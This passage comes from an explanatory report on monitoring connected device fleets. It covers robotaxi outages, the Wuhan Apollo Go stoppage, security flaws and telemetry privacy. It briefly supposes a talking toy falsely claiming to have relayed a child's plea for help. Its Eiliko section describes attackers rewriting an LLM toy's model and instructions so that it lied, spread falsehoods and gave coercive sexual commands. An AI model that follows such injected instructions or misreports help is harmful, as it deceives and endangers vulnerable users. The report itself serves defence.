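The operator has to choose at random which units get the new model. The engineering article *The On-Device LLM Problem Nobody Talks About* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends that apps choose a language model according to what each phone can run at that moment, given its memory and temperature. This is sensible for users, but stronger phones then get the larger or newer model, so comparing them with the remaining phones would measure the hardware as well as the model. The operator could avoid this by giving the new model to a random half of the phones that can run it and comparing that half with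 the other.

Staged rollouts are poor at catching rare faults. If the defect behind the thirteen events in Waymo's July filing had arrived in an update that went first to 5 per cent of the vehicles, the chance of seeing no event among them over the same period would have been 0.95¹³, or about 51 per cent. Simulation and replay have to cover such faults before the rollout starts.

Units can also affect one another. If updated robotaxis hesitate at junctions, they will also delay vehicles with the old software, so comparing the two groups will understate the delay the update causes. Updating whole cities at a time avoids most of this, but it leaves the operator with a few cities to compare instead of thousands of vehicles.

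### Choosing a response

Staff usually have to respond before they are sure of the cause, so they need to consider how easily they can undo a response as well as how fast it works. The times below are rough estimates for a connected fleet.

| Response | Time to take effect | Ease of reversal | Main harm or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Seconds to minutes, if staff are free | Each answer affects one situation | Bad advice; units block the way while they wait |
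| Restricting where units operate | Minutes | Easy | People in the area lose the service |
| Isolating a unit | Minutes to hours | Easy after an inspection | Little, unless the unit is in use |
| Rolling back software | Hours to days | Moderate | Old faults and security holes return |
| Stopping the fleet | Minutes for new trips, hours to clear the roads | Slow | Everyone loses the service; units may stop in dangerous places |
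| Recall | Days to months | Hard | Cost, and continued risk until the repair |

Remote assistance suits problems that the unit detects and a person can solve from a distance. Waymo still needs such help after expanding to 15 American cities, since its vehicles keep meeting situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). But assistance treats each case separately, so if hundreds of vehicles send the same request, the operator needs to change the rule that triggers it.

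Restricting where devices operate is often the best first response to a fault that appears only in certain places. If engineers think there is a 30 per cent chance that a robotaxi will misread closed freeway lanes, they can keep the fleet off freeways while they replay the recordings. If there is no fault, the company has lost some trips and can resume freeway service the same day. The restriction also has to specify what vehicles already on a freeway should do, because stopping there at once would create a worse danger.

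Isolating one unit doesn't help when other units share the defect. Rolling back an update works if the update caused the defect, but not if the cause is a change in the devices' environment. The old version may also not work with a newer map or with data that the new version has saved, so engineers should test the rollback before they release an update.

The harm of a complete stop depends on the product. Vacuum robots can stop for a week with little harm. A talking toy that goes silent may upset a child, so an operator that switches off its server should at least have the toy say that it is not working. Stopping robotaxis removes the risk from moving vehicles, but vehicles stopped in the wrong place can also be dangerous. The operator therefore needs separate commands for refusing new trips, finishing the current trip, parking at the next safe place and stopping immediately.

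A recall is a formal process for correcting a safety defect. For a robotaxi, the remedy may be a software update that doesn't require a workshop visit. A recall is too slow to be the first response, so the operator needs a quicker one, such as the freeway restrictions Waymo imposed before its July recall.

### When requests arrive faster than staff can answer

Remote assistance can fail even if every answer is correct. In an invented example, staff clear 80 requests a minute, but a shared problem makes 120 arrive. Let λ be the arrival rate and μ the rate at which staff clear requests. After t minutes, the queue Q and the waiting time W for the newest request are

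Q = (λ − μ) × t and W = Q ÷ μ

After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait five minutes. If arrivals then drop to 60 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another 20 minutes to clear.

Waiting vehicles can make this worse by blocking others, as happened during the San Francisco blackout. If every 100 waiting requests cause ten more each minute, the queue grows to 400 × (e − 1), or about 687 requests, after ten minutes, and the newest request waits more than eight and a half minutes.

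Staff would have to act early to prevent long waits. If two minutes is the longest acceptable wait, the queue can't exceed 160, and it reaches that size in four minutes even without the extra requests. Few operators could increase their staff by half in that time. An automatic rule that refuses new trips when the queue passes 80 would take effect after two minutes, though vehicles already on the road would keep making requests.

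Answering urgent requests first delays the others only slightly. Suppose 6 of the 120 requests each minute come from vehicles that block an emergency route or have a frightened passenger. If staff answer those at once, they can still answer 74 ordinary requests a minute. The newest ordinary request waits 400 ÷ 74 = 5.4 minutes, about 24 seconds longer than before. But the vehicle has to detect that its request is urgent, or the passenger or fire crew needs another way to report it.

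If staff can answer all questions about the same dark traffic light with one decision, and this halves the requests to 60 a minute, no lasting queue forms. But a mistaken decision would then affect every vehicle at that light.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. A traffic police officer said 100 or more cars had stopped, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

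Other estimates of how many cars stopped range from about 80 to 200. Sources agree even less on how many cars Apollo Go had in the city. 星島頭條's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives about 400, while Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, gives more than 1,000. The stoppage may therefore have affected anywhere from less than a tenth of the fleet to half of it. This uncertainty matters for diagnosis because investigators would want to know what the cars that kept driving had in common.

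One passenger, a Mr Lu, said his car stopped soon after 8 pm, up to an hour before the first calls that the police listed. He was on an elevated road with lorries passing quickly on both sides, and his calls from the car's screen kept cutting off. At about 10 pm the car drove itself to the shoulder, and he got out at about 11 pm, when police and an Apollo Go driver arrived. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger, whose car screen showed that help would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, he pressed the emergency button and reached an agent in under 20 seconds. The agent let him leave and offered a refund.

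Police reported no injuries. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports several crashes in which vehicles rear-ended stationary robotaxis, which is compatible with the police statement.

In the early hours of 1 April, police gave "system failure" as a preliminary judgement and said the investigation was continuing. The term could refer to a fault in the cars, the network or Baidu's servers.

Others have offered more specific causes. Customer-service staff blamed the network. An industry insider told The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that the cars had probably triggered a safety self-check. In July, 凤凰网科技 said, without naming a source, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud and made a "minimal-risk" stop. These accounts may describe different stages of the same failure, since losing the link could cause a car to fail its self-check.

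About a month after the stoppage, NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reported a different explanation. According to a preliminary finding, Baidu engineers had sent moving cars an unauthorised command to stop where they were and collect data. Carscoops attributes the claim about this command to an unnamed source. NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. On 5 September, FintecDaily wrote that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause, although a city official had promised in April that the findings would become public. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu still lists a "reported system failure".

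Baidu's logs could distinguish these explanations:

| Possible cause | What the logs should show |
|---|---|
| Lost link to the cloud | Heartbeats stop arriving shortly before the cars stop |
| Self-check without a lost link | Heartbeats continue, and each car records a failed check |
| Command from engineers | The server records sending the command, and the cars record receiving it |

The passengers' accounts are weaker evidence. Mr Lu's car could still drive after two hours, so a broken motor or sensor is unlikely, but either a restored link or a cancelled command would explain why it moved. The passenger who reached an agent quickly had some working connection, unless the emergency button uses a separate network. Another passenger, Ms Zhou, told reporters that her car displayed warnings and drove for more than ten minutes before it stopped. An order to stop on the spot would not easily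 explain that delay, although the cars may not all have received the order at the same time.

If engineers did send such a command, a staged rollout could have limited the damage. Operators often test new software on a few units first, but a command or a changed setting can stop as many vehicles as a faulty update. Sending the command to one parked car, then to one moving car with a safety driver, would have revealed the effect. The system could also block any command that would stop more than a few cars in traffic unless a second person approved it.

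Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. China then halted new permits for driverless vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that authorisation was available again by 23 July. In early August, users could again call cars in three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes these as outlying areas with simpler roads, and reports that people in one district waited a long time without getting a car. Restarting in a small area limits the harm if the fault returns, but quiet roads are a poor test of whether the cars would now behave better on a busy elevated road.

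### What a unit should do when it loses contact

For a single car, an immediate stop may be the safest response to an unexplained fault. In *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, 김 (2026) reports that Chinese commentators argue the same response endangers a city when dozens of cars stop together. One reason is that recovery crews can remove only so many cars at once. If ten crews each need 30 minutes to remove a car, clearing 100 cars takes five hours.

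Vehicles often lose their connection because they drive through tunnels and mobile networks have gaps. A lost connection doesn't show whether the car's cameras and brakes work. A car that can drive safely without contact should therefore continue for at least a short time. However, it can't ask for help or receive an order to stop until the connection returns, which becomes more serious the longer the gap lasts.

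The car could therefore respond in steps. For the first few seconds without contact, it could continue normally, because at 50 km/h it travels only 139 metres in ten seconds. After that, it could avoid junctions and manoeuvres where it often needs assistance. If contact does not return within a few minutes, it could finish the trip by a simple route or leave the road at the nearest safe place. It would need a stored map of such places and a plan that does not depend on the server. A draft Chinese standard would likewise require the car's own system to cope when communication or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网科技.

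The argument for stopping sooner is that a disconnected car can't receive a warning. If engineers discover that the brakes may fail, cars without contact will keep driving. The operator can reduce this risk by limiting how long a car may drive without contact, and shortening that limit while it investigates a serious fault. Stopping immediately in a traffic lane exposes the passenger to the vehicles behind, so it makes sense only if the car can no longer drive safely.

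Cars that lose contact at the same time should choose where to park with some randomness, within safe limits, so that they don't all head for the same place. If 1,000 cars reconnect and send their stored requests in the same second, staff who clear 80 a minute will need more than 12 minutes to answer them. Cars that have already solved the problem should therefore withdraw their requests before they reconnect.

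Passengers need a way to get help that doesn't depend on the failed link or put them in the queue for driving questions. The car can display where it plans to stop, switch on its hazard lights and indicate when it is safe to open the doors. A message that staff will arrive in five minutes is harmful if the car can't confirm that anyone is coming.

Other units have easier choices. A home robot can finish cleaning the room or return to its dock, if it can detect stairs without the server. A phone that runs its model locally can keep working and save its telemetry for later. A talking toy that depends on a server can say that it is offline, and it should not claim to have passed on a child's request for help.

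## Protecting the monitoring system from attack and false reports

A monitoring server connects to every unit in the fleet, and operators often use the same connection to send settings, updates and commands. Anyone who breaks into the server can do the same. One change on a shared server could affect 68,000 toys at once, while tampering with each toy by hand, at an hour apiece, would take an intruder nearly eight years.

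In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. Fortune (2026) reports that DJI's servers accepted the security token for his vacuum as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries. He could watch their cameras, switch on their microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) reports that he needed only a serial number to find a journalist's robot and see from its routine telemetry that it was cleaning the living room at 80 per cent battery. He reported the flaw, which DJI has reportedly fixed (Semafor, *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers*, 2026).

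Diagnostic tools carry the same risk. Yarbo, which makes robot mowers, had to repair its remote diagnostic system and sent a security update to every device. Owners who had taken their mowers offline for safety had to reconnect them to receive the update.

### The Energize Lab robots

In the summer of 2026 Azdoufal bought an Eiliko, a palm-sized talking robot from the Chinese company Energize Lab. According to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*, which draws on the report he published on GitHub, the robot sends its owner's speech to servers in Beijing. Software there transcribes the words and passes them to Qwen, a language model from Alibaba. The servers turn the model's answer into speech and send it back, so whoever controls the servers controls what the robot says.

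Azdoufal found that the robot's app used unencrypted addresses for all the company's servers, and that some systems did not check who was contacting them. A stranger could read conversations, and could also change the model that answered, its voice and the instructions that set its personality without the owner seeing any sign of the change. Azdoufal tested this on robots in English and French. The flaw that let anyone change the model received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

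TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes how The Verge investigated Azdoufal's claims with a robot of its own. A reporter bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes. It told the reporter, "Your secrets are safe with me." Within minutes Azdoufal had the full transcript. He then altered the robot's memory and its model's responses. The robot began calling the reporter Martha, invented a fatal car crash involving both parents, and maintained that the Earth is flat. Some safeguards still worked, and the robot advised against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands.

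Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once. The published tests changed only a few robots, so this claim is based on the design of the servers that all the robots share.

Cybernews reports that about 8.3 million conversations were exposed, while TechSpot reports 13 million, and Cybernews does not explain the difference. The Cybernews figure refers to one Alibaba database, so the higher count may include others. The two counts may also divide the same messages into conversations differently, or the higher count may be later. If the extra 4.7 million conversations all took place between June and October, each of 68,000 robots would have had about 0.6 a day, which is believable for a talking toy. Choosing between these explanations would require a date and a definition for each count.

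According to company data that Azdoufal obtained, Energize Lab had made about 171,000 robots, and owners had registered roughly 74,500. Between 61,500 and 68,000 had connected to the cloud in the past year. The widely reported figure of 68,000 is therefore the upper estimate for a whole year, and fewer robots were probably in use on any one day. Azdoufal also counted 103,956 household internet addresses, but providers often change a home's address, so the number of households may be much lower.

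Azdoufal also found that other attackers had already compromised a server that Energize Lab shared with two Pakistani organisations, installing malicious software in March 2026. He described the attackers as "one permission check away from replacing the firmware", the robots' built-in software, although there was no evidence that they had done so.

The Verge tried ten Energize Lab email addresses and approached employees through LinkedIn, but received no substantive answer in more than a month, according to Origo's *13 millió beszélgetéshez férhettek hozzá* (2026). Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tehlikeli oyuncak! Dünyada tepki topladı, Türkiye'de satışta* reports that the company has since acknowledged the main security problems and apologised. The company said it had closed outside access, disabled the interface for changing the robots' answers remotely, and suspended the robots' long-term memory.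 These steps should prevent the changes that Azdoufal demonstrated, but only reliable records of who used the servers could establish whether anyone else made such changes first.

### One flaw in every unit

Energize Lab's main weaknesses were on its servers, but a flaw in the units themselves can affect just as many devices, because units with the same software usually have the same flaws. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed flaws in the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, that could let an attacker control the computer that moves it. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Laflamme used only two G1s in one room to test whether an attack could spread between robots, and that it was unconfirmed whether the flaws affected other Unitree models.

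Unitree fixed a missing ownership check in its cloud service in July. On 1 September it released new robot software that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked this, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

The same article describes a public database of robot vulnerabilities that the Robotic Hacking Community launched in December 2026. Of its 255 robot-specific entries, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group had confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127, about half, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. Manufacturers may have fixed some of the other flaws without announcing it.

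Peer comparison needs most devices to be healthy, so it also becomes unreliable if an attacker uses a shared flaw to take over most of the fleet.

### False reports and a poisoned baseline

Most of a monitoring system's data about a unit comes from the unit's own software. An attacker who controls that software can make the unit report a normal temperature, a regular heartbeat and the latest version number, so the absence of alarms shows only that the reports look normal.

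False reports can also protect a faulty unit that the attacker has never touched, by changing what counts as normal. Suppose healthy home robots draw an average of 1.0 amp through a wheel motor, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the monitor flags any score above 3. A worn motor that draws 1.5 amps scores 5. The table shows what happens to its score if some of the fleet's reports falsely give 2.0 amps:

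| Share of reports that are false | Score from mean and standard deviation | Score from median and median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the system uses the mean, making a tenth of the reports false is more than enough to hide the worn motor. The median works much better, but it also fails once somewhere between 20 and 30 per cent of the reports are false, mainly because they make the fleet look more varied than it is.

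The attack in this example would be easy to notice. If 10 per cent of a fleet of 10,000 sent false reports, a median-based monitor would flag all 1,000. Staff should therefore stop updating the baseline when the number of outliers jumps, and find out why it jumped before they dismiss the reports as sensor errors. False readings that change slowly are harder to notice, and staff need the fixed baseline to catch them, as they do for slow faults.

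False reports can also provoke the wrong response. If many units falsely report docking failures after an update, staff may roll back the update and remove a security fix it contained. False requests for help can fill the remote-assistance queue and delay answers to real ones.

An attacker may not need to hijack any real units to do this. If the server accepts reports from any plausible serial number, an attacker can add 4,300 invented robots to a fleet of 10,000 real ones and supply 30 per cent of the reports. Serial numbers are hard to keep secret. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher saw more than 1.5 million of them by watching the network traffic of Shark robot vacuums in one cloud region for 24 hours.

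### Keys and signatures

Operators usually defend against fake units by giving each real unit its own pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays in the unit, which uses it to calculate a signature for each message. The operator keeps the matching public key, which the server uses to check the signature. If anyone alters even one digit of the message, the check fails.

A valid signature proves that someone with the unit's private key signed that exact message. It does not prove that the message is true, because a hijacked robot can sign a false temperature. It also does not prove that the message is new, so the unit should include a counter in each signed message. The server can then reject message 8,201 if it has already received one with that number.

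Giving each device its own key limits the damage from a stolen key only if the server also limits what each key can do. Shark's vacuums each had their own digital certificate, which serves the same purpose as a key, but the permissions were so broad that anyone with one vacuum's certificate could send commands to others in the same cloud region. A researcher tested this on two vacuums he owned. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, corrected the permissions on its servers by 20 July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

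DJI and Unitree made a similar mistake. Their servers recognised a valid token or account but did not check whether it belonged to the owner of that particular robot. PhoneArena's *Researchers find that a new children's AI toy might be putting them* reports the same kind of failure by the maker of the Bondu talking toys, whose website for parents admitted anyone with a Google account, exposing over 50,000 chat transcripts. Encrypting the connection would not have helped in any of these cases, because the server would still have sent the data to the wrong person.

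Operators should also sign their commands, so that units can reject forged ones. Signing commands to the robot would not have been enough for Eiliko, because the model and its instructions were on the server. The server program that runs the model would also have had to check a signature on the instructions before using them, and the company would have had to keep the signing key on a different machine.

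### Logs that reveal an edit

After an attack, engineers need to know whether the log still contains what the system originally wrote. An append-only log accepts new records but offers no way to change old ones. Software can't reliably stop someone who controls the whole computer from changing old records, so a good log also makes changes detectable.

One way to do this is a hash chain. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length. Each record rᵢ gets a code that depends on the record and on the code before it:

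hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. Let the new code be the remainder after dividing 31 × hᵢ₋₁ + rᵢ by 997, and let the chain start at 1. A robot records four motor temperatures, including one of 88 °C. Someone later changes that record to 45 °C:

| Record | Original temperature | Original code | Edited temperature | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 72 | 41 | 72 |
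| 2 | 43 | 281 | 43 | 281 |
| 3 | 88 | 823 | 45 | 780 |
| 4 | 44 | 632 | 44 | 296 |

The fourth temperature is the same as before, but its code has changed from 632 to 296. An operator who kept the original final code can tell that someone altered the log. In this toy version, an attacker could easily choose other false temperatures that also produce a final code of 632. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same code.

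The final code has to be stored somewhere the attacker can't reach, because otherwise the attacker can edit the log and recalculate the whole chain. A robot could include its latest code in every heartbeat. With a heartbeat every five minutes, an attacker could rewrite at most the last five minutes of the log without contradicting a code the operator already has. The heartbeat should also include the number of records, so that the operator knows how long the log should be.

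The chain proves that the records have not changed since the operator received the code, but not that they were true when the robot wrote them. It also doesn't stop an operator from editing its own logs unless somebody outside the company holds the codes. In the Wuhan robotaxi dispute, codes deposited outside Baidu before the stoppage ended would have helped investigators decide whether to trust the server's record of its commands.

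### Hardware attestation

A hijacked robot can falsely report that it runs approved software. *Hardware attestation* moves that report from the robot's main software to a separate security chip. When the robot starts, each program is hashed before it runs, and the chip combines the hashes into one value R, much as in a log:

R(new) = H(R(old), hash of the next program)

The operator then sends the robot a random number. The chip signs R together with that number, using a key that never leaves the chip, and the operator compares R with the value expected for the approved version. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an answer the chip gave before the attack.

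A correct answer is good evidence that the robot started with the approved software. Unlike peer comparison, this check still works if most of the fleet is compromised, because the operator compares each robot with a known value. But approved software may contain a flaw, and an attacker who exploits it while the robot is running may leave R unchanged. The operator can limit how long an attacker stays in control by restarting robots regularly, but a permanent fix needs an update. Attestation also doesn't check the sensors. A temperature sensor that has come loose from the motor will give a low reading even if the robot is running approved software.

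A security chip can have flaws of its own. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design, and its developers have since patched it.

Attesting a toy such as Eiliko would prove very little, because its software could be exactly what Energize Lab shipped while the server sent it an attacker's words. The operator would also have to attest the server, and include the model and its instructions in the measurements.

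### Separating reading from commanding

Most people who look at a fleet's data never need to change a unit. An engineer who studies battery wear only needs to read voltages, so a password stolen from that engineer should not let anyone move a robot or rewrite a toy's personality. The operator can enforce this by using separate servers and keys for reading data and controlling units. A breach of the reading server would then expose data but would not give the attacker control.

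Read access also needs limits. A customer account normally reads data from one or two vacuums, so an alarm on any customer account that reads from more than ten would have detected a token that worked on thousands. The operator can count these reads on the server, without relying on what the units report.

Commands need stricter controls because a single one can affect every unit. Besides requiring a second person's approval, the operator can limit how fast a change spreads. If Energize Lab's servers had allowed changes to only 1 per cent of 68,000 robots an hour, an attacker whom staff noticed after two hours would have reached 1,360 of them. The limit has to be on a system the attacker doesn't control, or the attacker can remove it.

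Slow rollouts also delay urgent repairs. At 1 per cent of the fleet an hour, a security correction would take more than four days to reach every unit. Operators therefore need an emergency procedure that replaces the slow rollout with extra approvals, and they should practise it. As a last defence, the units themselves can reject dangerous commands. A robotaxi on an elevated road, for example, could reject a command to stop in its lane unless its own sensors detected a danger ahead.

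### Observation from outside the unit

Some evidence about a unit doesn't pass through its software. A home robot may report that it is docked with its camera off while the home's internet router shows it sending 2 Mb/s to an unfamiliar address. That is 900 MB an hour, more than 600 times what the robot's routine counters would send in a day, so the report and the traffic can't both be normal. Network traffic can also expose telemetry that the manufacturer never disclosed, as researchers found with Unitree's G1.

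The methods described earlier for learning a device's normal traffic can detect such conflicts automatically. They work best on the router, because an attacker who controls the robot can also disable a monitor running on it. Encryption usually hides the content of the traffic but not its volume or destination, so a small false message to the usual server would look ordinary.

The router would also have missed the changes to Eiliko, because the altered answers came from Energize Lab's own servers, like all the toy's answers. A better check would have been to keep several robots in the company's office, ask them the same questions every hour and compare their answers with approved ones. This would probably reveal a fleet-wide change of model or instructions within a few rounds. It would not detect a change to one customer's robot, so the server should also compare every robot's current settings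 with the last ones that staff approved.

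## Protecting the people whom the telemetry describes

Even if an operator keeps every intruder out of its servers, it can still learn a great deal about people who never meant to share anything with it. When Azdoufal saw that a journalist's DJI vacuum was cleaning the living room, he was reading data that the robot routinely sent to the company.

### What device-health data reveals

A robot vacuum's operating hours show when a household cleans, and after a few weeks they can show when people go out or leave for a holiday. Encryption doesn't fully hide this from someone who can watch the network. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security and privacy, cites research that identified cleaning times and household routines from a vacuum's encrypted traffic. Other studies it cites reconstructed the workflows of industrial robots in the same way. Those workflows can include people. If one worker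 hands parts to a robot arm that reports how long it waits for each part, the waiting times also record that worker's pace.

Driving records can reveal a route even after a company has removed the GPS coordinates. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CANTraj* on drives by 94 people. Speed gives the distance a car has covered and steering gives its turns, so software can search the road map for a path that fits both. When the software knew where a car started and which way it was facing, it recovered 87 per cent of five-minute routes, compared with 56 per cent from speed alone. A route counted as recovered if at least 80 per cent of it lay within 50 metres of the predicted path. The map-based methods still largely worked when steering angles were rounded to 10 degrees or speeds to one metre per second. A carmaker or insurer usually has the owner's address, which is the starting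 point of many trips.

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CAN-Trace Attack*, used only speed and accelerator pedal position, and assumed the attacker knew the city or suburb but not the starting point. Their software treats each long stop or release of the pedal as a junction, calculates the distances between junctions, and looks for a chain of streets whose junctions are spaced the same way. They report success rates of up to 91 per cent in an urban area and 99 per cent in a suburban one. These figures are not comparable with the 87 per cent because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the earlier score can combine several candidate routes.

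Linking an unnamed record to a particular driver is harder. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025), which presents driving data from volunteers, argues that only someone who already holds comprehensive data about the volunteers could identify them. That is reassuring for a small research dataset, but the operator of a large fleet may well hold such data about its customers.

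Owners and passengers have accepted some terms, even if few read them, but a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi or a child who talks to a friend's toy has accepted none. Event-triggered recording makes this worse, because a vehicle that saves a clip whenever it brakes hard will often record the person it braked for. *Beyond Tasks* (2026), a paper on companion robots, treats how to protect bystanders and when a robot should sense at all as open research problems. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) recommends a visible light or similar sign whenever a robot records or transmits. A visitor who notices the light can leave the room but can't recover what the robot has already sent. The paper also recommends that robots keep one household member's information from the others, but an operator can easily undo this by showing the full log to the account holder.

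### The Unitree G1 study

Two papers from September 2025 examine what the G1 humanoid robot sends to its maker, Unitree. The longer one, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, is by Mayoral-Vilches (2025), who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics. The shorter one, *Cybersecurity AI*, is by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025).

The G1 encrypts its reports, so the researchers could not have read them just by watching the network. They had access to the robot's computer, and on 9 September they spent ten minutes recording the data that its programs passed to the encryption software.

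Every 300 seconds the robot sent a message of about 4.5 KB. It contained the voltages, currents and temperatures of the battery cells, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and the load on the processor, memory and disk. It also listed which software services were switched on, including those for voice and perception. The traffic went to two servers. The robot connected to them within five seconds of start-up and reconnected automatically after an interruption. Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, no request for consent and no way to opt out.

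Most of those readings are ordinary health data that an engineer would want. The more serious allegation, made in the longer paper's abstract, is that the robot also transmits audio and visual data. The shorter paper states that the limited inspection could not confirm this. The robot is capable of it, since its microphones record continuously and it has software for streaming video to the cloud.

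The study's totals suggest that the robot did not stream continuously to these two servers. In ten minutes it sent 187,378 bytes to one and 27,301 to the other, whereas ten minutes of video at 2 Mb/s would take up 150 MB, and ordinary compressed speech at 16 kb/s 1.2 MB. The study also gives rates of 1.03 and 0.39 Mb/s, but at those rates the servers would have received about 77 MB and 29 MB, so either one set of figures is wrong or they measure different things. Even if the totals are right, two or three reports of 4.6 KB account for at most 14 KB of the 187 KB. The rest could include a written transcript, since 1,500 words need only about 9 KB. The robot's chat software also had a separate connection to a third server, which these totals don't cover.

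The researchers claim that the telemetry breaches two articles of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Article 6 requires a legal ground for processing personal data, and Article 13 requires a company to tell people what it collects from them and why. If buyers received no such information, the claim under Article 13 is the stronger one. A lack of consent does not by itself breach Article 6, because a company may rely on another ground, such as a contract or a legitimate interest. Both claims also require the data to be personal. A joint temperature is personal data if the serial number stored with it can be traced to an identifiable buyer. The shorter paper's abstract calls the alleged breaches "violations", but its conclusion calls them "potential violations", which fits the evidence better.

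Alias Robotics develops the defensive AI software that both papers recommend, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. But someone else with a G1 could check the recording, and Unitree did not deny in its reply that the robots send data. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company said on 29 September that its robots work offline by default and that users must authorise an internet connection. Once connected, a robot sends basic data such as its serial number and health status to servers in Singapore or the local region. Unitree said it collects no private or sensitive data without consent.

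"Health status" fairly describes most of what the researchers recorded. The robot's configuration also lists one server for China and another as the default, which is consistent with Unitree's account, although a server's name does not show where it is located. The researchers and Unitree disagree most about permission. A customer who connects a robot to Wi-Fi to use its voice functions has authorised the connection but may not realise that it also carries telemetry.

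Reports of the allegation have since become firmer. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) said that the data "could potentially include" audio and video. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) described Alias Robotics as alleging that the G1 regularly transmitted both. According to the same article, no independent audit was known to have settled the matter.

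Owners of other robots may not be able to keep them offline. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a later study that used Alias Robotics' software on three kinds of consumer robot, found that one sent its location without encryption and had a mobile-network connection that no documented setting could switch off. That robot also stored more than 456 MB of 3D maps of the owner's property.

### Collecting less and keeping it for less time

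The simplest protection is to leave out data the operator doesn't need. To find a worn wheel motor, an engineer needs the current and the type of floor, but not the name of the room or the hour of the day. A robot could send one daily summary at a random time, which would hide when the household cleans. But the operator could not later answer questions that depend on the time of day, such as whether a fault occurs only at night.

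Processing data on the unit gives people more protection. The operator can send each robot the fleet's normal range, and the robot can compare its own readings against it. A robot with a worn motor can then report only that it has a fault, or alert only its owner. Processing on the unit also avoids sending images to outside services. According to research cited in *SoK*, those images may reveal more of a scene than detecting an object requires. But the operator then depends on the unit's own software, which may be faulty or controlled by an attacker.

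Keeping data for only a short time limits what a thief, a new owner of the company or someone with a court order can obtain. But it also makes slow or rare faults, such as the one in Waymo's July filing, harder to investigate. An operator can reduce this problem by keeping different records for different periods. For example, it might delete readings linked to a particular home robot after 30 days but keep averages for groups of robots for years. *Humanoid Factors* recommends stating in advance what data a robot stores on board and elsewhere, how long the data stays there, and whether the company will use it for training.

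### Group sizes and secure aggregation

Averages protect people only if the groups are large enough, so operators often suppress any result from fewer than, say, 50 units, much as Clio discards small clusters of conversations. But two results that each meet the minimum can still reveal one household's data when compared. If an apartment building has 51 robots and 12 of them ran after midnight last month, the operator may publish that figure. If one household then moves out and the operator publishes a corrected figure for the same month, 11 of 50, anyone who knows which household left can tell that its robot ran after midnight.

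A minimum group size also leaves the operator with every individual value. *Secure aggregation* lets the operator learn a total without seeing the values behind it. Each pair of units agrees on a random number, then one unit adds it to its own value and the other subtracts it from its own. All calculations wrap round at a fixed limit, here 100.

| Robot | True fault bit | Shared random numbers | What the robot sends |
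|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +37 (with B), +52 (with C) | 89 |
| B | 1 | −37 (with A), +18 (with C) | 82 |
| C | 0 | −52 (with A), −18 (with B) | 30 |

The operator adds 89, 82 and 30 to get 201, which wraps round to 1. The random numbers cancel out, so the operator learns that one robot has a fault, but each message alone looks like a random number from 0 to 99.

If robot C loses its connection before it sends anything, its random numbers don't cancel and the total is meaningless. Units often drop out, so practical systems give the other units encrypted pieces of the information needed to remove the missing robot's numbers. An operator could also cheat by filling a group with invented robots whose values it knows, then subtracting those values from the total to learn the one real household's value. A hijacked robot can send 5,000 instead of 0 or 1 without being identified. Cryptographic proofs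 that each value lies within the permitted range can prevent such out-of-range values, but they require more computation, and a hijacked robot can still falsely send a 1.

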